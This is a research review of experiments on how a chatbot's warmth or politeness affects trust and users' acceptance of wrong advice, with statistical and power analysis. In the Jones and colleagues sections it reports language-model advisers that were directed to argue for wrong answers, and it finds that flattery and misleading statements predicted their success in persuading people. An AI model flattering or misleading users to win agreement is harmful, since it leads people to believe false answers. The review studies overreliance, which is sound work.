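Su's experiment tested whether risk changes how people respond to a chatbot's style. Its 227 American participants read about Anna, who asked an AI chatbot about either a security alert on her Google account or wearing a mask on the bus. The chatbot replied in a precise or a supportive style, and participants rated how likely they would be to follow its advice if they were Anna. They made no decisions of their own, and the advice was sensible in every case.

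The steps were similar in both styles, but the supportive reply also acknowledged Anna's worries, asked what concerned her most and offered further help. In the security scenario, this made it more than four times as long as the precise one. Participants rated it only slightly more supportive (5.69 out of 7, against 5.36; p = 0.054).

Su separated trust based on competence and reliability from trust based on feeling cared for. The supportive style raised feeling-based trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.044). It seemed to lower competence-based trust by 0.26 points, but this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.079).

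| Change in intention per extra point of trust | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Competence-based trust | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Feeling-based trust | 0.29 | −0.06 |

Competence-based trust predicted the intention to follow the advice at both levels of risk. Feeling-based trust predicted it only when the risk was low, and this difference between risk levels was significant (p = 0.011). Su concludes that people care less about emotional support, and more about competence, when the stakes are higher. However, the links between trust and intention are correlations, because Su assigned the styles but did not control participants' trust.

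Su's estimates suggest that a supportive tone makes people less likely to follow low-risk advice. At low risk, the supportive style raised intention to follow the advice by 0.04 points through feeling-based trust and lowered it by 0.22 points through competence-based trust. Only the decrease was statistically significant. Su does not report the total effect of style on intention, which would have been the simplest result to interpret because of random assignment.

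Risk did not significantly change the effect of style on either kind of trust (p = 0.138 and 0.170), or style's indirect effects on intention. The high-risk and low-risk stories also differed in other ways. Anna was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk versions and a college student in the low-risk ones. In the mask scenario, more passengers wore masks in the high-risk version than in the low-risk one, where few did. Participants may have responded to Anna's age or the other passengers' behavior. The risk ratings were also not very far apart, at 6.4 out of 10 for the high-risk stories and 5.2 for the low-risk ones.

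## Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments on friendly or polite assistants tested different kinds of tone and measured different outcomes, so some of their results only seem to conflict. A dash in the table means that a detail is unknown or does not apply.

| Experiment | Friendlier tone | Advice visible | Share of advice that was wrong | Users learned if they were right | Outcome | Effect of friendlier tone |
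|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Miller, engine aid | Advance warning, no interruptions | Yes | 20% or 40% | – | Faults diagnosed | More |
| Guyton, matching task | Praise and apologies in feedback | Yes | 20% or 40% | After every trial | Best pairs found | Fewer in one of two tasks |
| Pak and colleagues, quiz | Phrases such as "with respect" | Yes | 30% | After every question | Wrong answers accepted | Fewer |
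| Yazan and colleagues, search | Praise, emojis, offers of help | Yes | 50% | No | Wrong answers accepted | More |
| Zhou and colleagues, trivia game | Greeting | No | – | – | Reliance on hidden answers | Very slightly more |
| Liao and Sundar, health assistant | Small talk, memory, gradual typing | Yes | Apparently all | Some could click to check | Credibility ratings | Higher |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood barrier | Praise, emojis | Yes | No right answer | – | Decisions changed | No difference |

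Only the quiz and the search experiment counted how often people accepted wrong answers that they could read, and their results point in opposite directions. The other experiments in the table measured something else, so they don't contradict either result.

The quiz and the search experiment differed in tone, error rate, feedback, number of questions and whether people could look things up. Their results alone can't show which of these differences mattered, but other experiments have separately varied feedback or the information a tone conveys. The conflict could also be due to chance.

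### Learning how good the adviser is

Students in the quiz experiment saw whether their choice was correct after each question, but participants in the search experiment never found out. The feedback might have exposed the polite chatbot's mistakes before its tone could influence students. People in the search experiment had less evidence about the chatbot and more reason to go by its tone.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how feedback changes reliance on an adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always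 argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant.

| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
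| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who learned the right answers relied much less on an AI adviser that had been wrong, but without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no clear difference. The first two experiments used the question each participant was least sure about, which left little room for acceptance to rise. Experiment 3 gives the best evidence because it used a question that participants had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and it assigned feedback at random. The 10-point gap without feedback has a margin of error of about 20 points, so an adviser's record may still matter somewhat without feedback. But the effect of the record was significantly larger with feedback (p < 0.001).

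Feedback made people less likely to accept errors from an adviser with a bad record, but more likely to accept the first error from one with a good record. The adviser's final answer in Experiment 3 was always wrong, so the percentages there are rates of accepted errors. People who knew that the adviser had been right four times accepted its error 67% of the time, while people who had the same adviser but no feedback accepted it 38% of the time.

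The quiz chatbot was right 70% of the time, while students without it scored 39%, so feedback would mostly have taught students to follow it. This fits how often students accepted wrong answers from both the neutral chatbot (about 83%) and the polite one (about 67%).

It is harder to see why feedback would make people less likely to accept errors from a polite chatbot than from a neutral one. Feedback could weaken the influence of tone by giving people better evidence to judge by, but it would have to reverse that influence to explain the conflict. Perhaps people feel more let down when a polite assistant is wrong. Jones and colleagues did not vary tone, so their experiments can't test this. Guyton's participants also got feedback after every trial, and the group with polite feedback did worse in the taxi task, so politeness doesn't reliably help when people get feedback.

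Pak and colleagues could check their existing data for an effect of feedback. If politeness reduced acceptance only after students had seen the chatbot make mistakes, the two groups' acceptance rates should have been similar at first and then diverged. A novelty effect would produce the opposite pattern.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance on the AI adviser was high from the beginning. In Experiment 4, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. If people already accept most of what an AI tells them, a warmer tone has little room to increase acceptance.

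Participants' ratings of the advisers also differed from their behaviour. In Experiment 2, participants who had no feedback correctly judged that the unhelpful adviser made more mistakes than the helpful one, but both advisers persuaded them equally often. In Experiment 1, people rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but accepted its final answer 61% of the time.

These advisers were deliberately persuasive, and nobody paid participants for correct answers. Someone with money at stake might learn more from an adviser's mistakes. An ordinary chatbot that is wrong by accident may also argue less forcefully.

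### When tone is a clue to the answer

Tone could help people catch errors if it differed between right and wrong answers. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) tested this with a spoken aid called SAM in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. According to their theory, the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), human-like features help people use automation well only if those features help them predict its errors.

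In the experiment, 98 students looked at 96 ships through a simulated periscope and judged each ship's type and heading. SAM also gave a judgement, which was right half the time, and students could accept or replace it. For one group, SAM spoke in a monotone. For another, its voice rose and fell at random. For a third, its voice fell when the advice was right and rose on whichever part was wrong, sounding unsure. All students got feedback after each ship.

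| | Monotone | Random inflection | Informative inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated human-likeness | 0.93 | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence when accepting advice (out of 7) | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |

Random inflection made SAM seem more human but didn't help students tell its good advice from its bad. The evidence for no difference in sensitivity (d′) was 4.65 times as strong as the evidence for a difference. Informative inflection more than doubled d′, from 2.06 to 4.54. Someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice at the lower value, and about 99% and 1% at the higher.

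The students without informative inflection could still use visibility to judge SAM's advice. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, and the researchers had warned everyone that poor visibility caused problems. Someone who accepted all advice in clear weather, rejected all of it in fog and guessed in haze would have a d′ of about 1.9, close to what the monotone and random groups achieved.

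The informative voice perfectly signalled whether the advice was correct, and Carter and colleagues had trained that group to recognise it. A student could have accepted and rejected advice almost perfectly without looking at the ships. The experiment is therefore little guide to whether people notice a faint, unexplained hint in a chatbot's prose. Inflection is also different from friendliness. A friendly tone that carried no information might still make people more willing to accept all advice, but the paper reports only d′, which measures how well students told good advice from bad, and not the criterion, which measures how readily they accepted advice overall.

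That would fit the search experiment, in which warmth seemed to make the criterion more lenient but hardly changed d′. In the quiz, d′ rose, and the polite Hearst Castle answer contained a hint of doubt only in its false version. If other answers had the same flaw, the quiz may have tested wording that partly revealed which answers were wrong, whereas the search experiment tested friendliness that appeared with every answer.

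Hints would have to be common or powerful to explain the whole quiz result, however. The effect on all false answers is

drop in acceptance = share of false answers with a hint × drop caused by a hint

Acceptance of false answers in the quiz fell by about 16 points. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points compared with unhedged answers in the same group. If the hints in the quiz had the same effect, nearly every polite false answer would need one to account for the drop. If only half had one, each hint would have to lower acceptance by about 32 points.

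Feedback could have made weak hints more effective. Over 30 questions, a student who saw when they had chosen a false option might have learned that a certain kind of odd phrasing went with wrong answers. In the periscope task, d′ rose from 3.16 over the first 16 ships to 3.85 over the last 16 with informative inflection, but did not improve with random inflection. (Both figures are below the overall 4.54, probably because adjustments for perfect scores limit d′ more when there are few trials.) Feedback and informative wording may therefore have worked together in the quiz. If so, the polite group's advantage should have grown during the quiz, mainly on answers that contained a hint.

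### How many people it takes to detect a small effect

An experiment's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level. If each person sees one wrong answer, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes

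n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

people per group, and a rise to 60% takes about 385.

Showing each person several wrong answers reduces these numbers, but not in proportion, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is likelier to accept the next. If each person sees m wrong answers and acceptance of any two of them has a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by

[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

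The table assumes a correlation of 0.35.

| Wrong answers per person | People per group to detect 50% → 55% | People per group to detect 50% → 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 385 |
| 3 | 885 | 220 |
| 9 | 660 | 160 |

The multiplier never falls below the correlation, however many questions each person answers, so detecting a 5-point rise would take at least about 550 people per group.

The search experiment had about 100 people per group and three wrong answers each. By this calculation, it had roughly a 16% chance of detecting a 5-point rise and a 48% chance of detecting a 10-point rise. It could reliably detect only a rise of about 15 points or more. The quiz had nine wrong answers per student but only 52 and 68 students in the two chatbot groups, so it could reliably detect only a rise of about 17 points or more.

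Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 100 people per group and three wrong answers each, a difference must be at least 10 points to be significant. If the true rise were 5 points, every significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true size. The search experiment's estimated gap of about 10 points could be inflated for this reason, although its adjustment for trust might have hidden part of a real effect.

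Chance is an unlikely explanation for the conflict. If friendliness raised acceptance by 5 points, an experiment of this size would find a significant effect in the opposite direction only about 0.2% of the time. The quiz experiment found a 16-point drop, with a rough margin of error of 7 points, while the search experiment found a 10-point rise, with a margin of about 9. The two estimates are more than four standard errors apart, so they are unlikely to be estimates of the same effect.

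Only the quiz result is hard to attribute to chance. If warmth had no effect in the search experiment, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still arise about 3% of the time, and Yazan and colleagues tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The increase in accepted errors may therefore not be real, in which case it doesn't need to be reconciled with the quiz result. Most likely, the quiz measured a real effect of its particular wording, whether or not politeness caused it, and the search experiment found a small general effect of warmth or none.

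The null result in the flood-barrier experiment is too imprecise to show whether warmth affects acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones. Testing this could require about twice as many participants, because researchers have to compare two uncertain effects.

### Checking and everyday scrutiny

If warmth leads users to accept more errors, they might be checking the assistant's advice less. They might also assume that a likeable assistant is competent, think less carefully because they are in a good mood, or hesitate to contradict a friendly partner. Researchers have measured checking and perceived competence in experiments with friendly AI assistants, but the evidence on mood and reluctance is at best indirect.

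Yazan and colleagues directly recorded users' checking and found no significant effect of warmth, although their margins of error are wide enough to include a large one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence from outside experiments. It analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user messages that followed them, drawn from two public collections of conversations, one shared by users and one contributed with their consent.

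A language model labelled each user message. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned 28.7% of them, by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing them, and continued without visible doubt in the other cases.

This doesn't mean that people verify 28.7% of what chatbots tell them. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure only consults the same source again. The data also exclude answers that nobody replied to. They can't show whether someone checked an answer elsewhere, so a person who searched the web and then continued the conversation without mentioning it would count as accepting the answer.

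Biswas and Lin coded answers for wording about confidence, but not for warmth. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. After answers with strong expressions of certainty, the ratio of disputing to accepting was 8% higher, with no clear difference in checking. These correlations could arise because chatbots express more doubt on difficult topics.

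The features of an answer poorly predicted what the user did next. A model using them had an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is guessing. The topic and type of the opening request, together with the position in the conversation, predicted it slightly better (0.592). Some conversations also contained far more doubt than others. Among those with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. This resembles the firm checking habits in the search experiment, which a change of tone may barely affect.

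Chatbots also rarely linked to sources that users could check. Biswas and Lin detected references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.3%. Their detector sometimes mistook ordinary language for an appeal to authority, so the true share may be closer to 21%, which is still many times the share with a link. Users have to find a source themselves before they can check an answer without a link, however friendly the assistant is.

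Researchers could take a first look at warmth by coding the same collections for compliments, emojis and offers of help. They would still need an experiment to establish cause, since chatbots may be warmer with users who are already friendly and trusting.

### From liking to competence

People may assume that someone with one good quality has others, so a likeable assistant could seem more knowledgeable than it is. The results with AI are inconsistent. Greetings slightly raised competence ratings in the Rel-A.I. game, but polite wording made little difference to competence ratings in the quiz. The supportive style in Su's thesis seemed, if anything, to lower trust in the chatbot's competence.

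A correlation between liking and perceived competence is weak evidence that liking an adviser makes it seem more competent, because competence can also make an adviser likeable. In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 3, when participants learned the right answers, they rated the helpful adviser as more likeable than the unhelpful one. The experiment varied which answers the adviser argued for, not how friendly it was meant to be.

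A competent appearance doesn't necessarily affect behaviour either. In the periscope experiment, Carter and colleagues represented SAM to half the students with a robot face that 50 online workers had picked as the most competent and trustworthy of ten, and to the other half with a camera lens. Trust ratings were 4.93 in both groups, and the evidence favoured no difference in d′.

### Good moods and careful thought

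In *On Being Happy and Gullible*, Forgas and East (2008) put people in a good, neutral or bad mood and then had them judge whether others were lying. People in a bad mood were more sceptical and better at detecting lies, while those in a good mood were more trusting. If a warm chatbot cheers people up, they might examine its answers less closely.

None of the experiments in the table tests this explanation, which requires evidence that the chatbot improved people's mood and that the better mood made them accept more errors. A greeting probably affects mood much less than the methods psychologists use to induce one. Students in the quiz found the task more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot, which is a slight reason to doubt the explanation, because one would expect the opposite if politeness had made them think less. However, Pak and colleagues did not measure mood.

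There is better evidence that careful thought protects people from wrong advice. Across their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the adviser won about 4 percentage points less often for each additional standard deviation in a participant's need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking hard. People who claimed more expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade. If a friendly tone did discourage careful thought, it could therefore increase overreliance even among people who know the subject.

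### Reluctance to contradict a friendly partner

Users' reluctance to contradict a friendly chatbot seems unlikely to explain the quiz or search results, because participants chose their answers on a separate form and never had to tell the chatbot that they disagreed. It could matter more in ordinary conversation, where disagreeing with a friendly chatbot might feel rude, as it can with a friendly person.

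The most relevant evidence concerns flattery. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the persuasive techniques in thousands of conversations from their study. When an AI adviser flattered someone in its first message, the odds that the person later adopted its answer were about 2.5 times as high as when it didn't, after adjustment for several features of the person's opening message. In a separate analysis of whole conversations that considered all the techniques together, only flattery and misleading statements still predicted success.

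The advisers chose when to flatter, so this doesn't show that flattery caused the agreement. They may have complimented people who already sounded open to persuasion, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for that. Even if flattery did increase agreement, it could have done so by improving people's mood or making the adviser more likeable rather than by making disagreement feel rude.

Participants also seem to have believed the answers they adopted. In Experiment 1, their average confidence on the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards. Someone who agreed only to be polite would have had no reason to report such high confidence.

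An experiment could test whether people agree with a warm chatbot out of courtesy or because they believe it. Some people would give their final answer to the chatbot, and others would give it privately. If a warm tone increased agreement only among people who answered the chatbot, they would probably have agreed because they were reluctant to contradict it. If it increased private agreement just as much, people would have come to believe the wrong answer.
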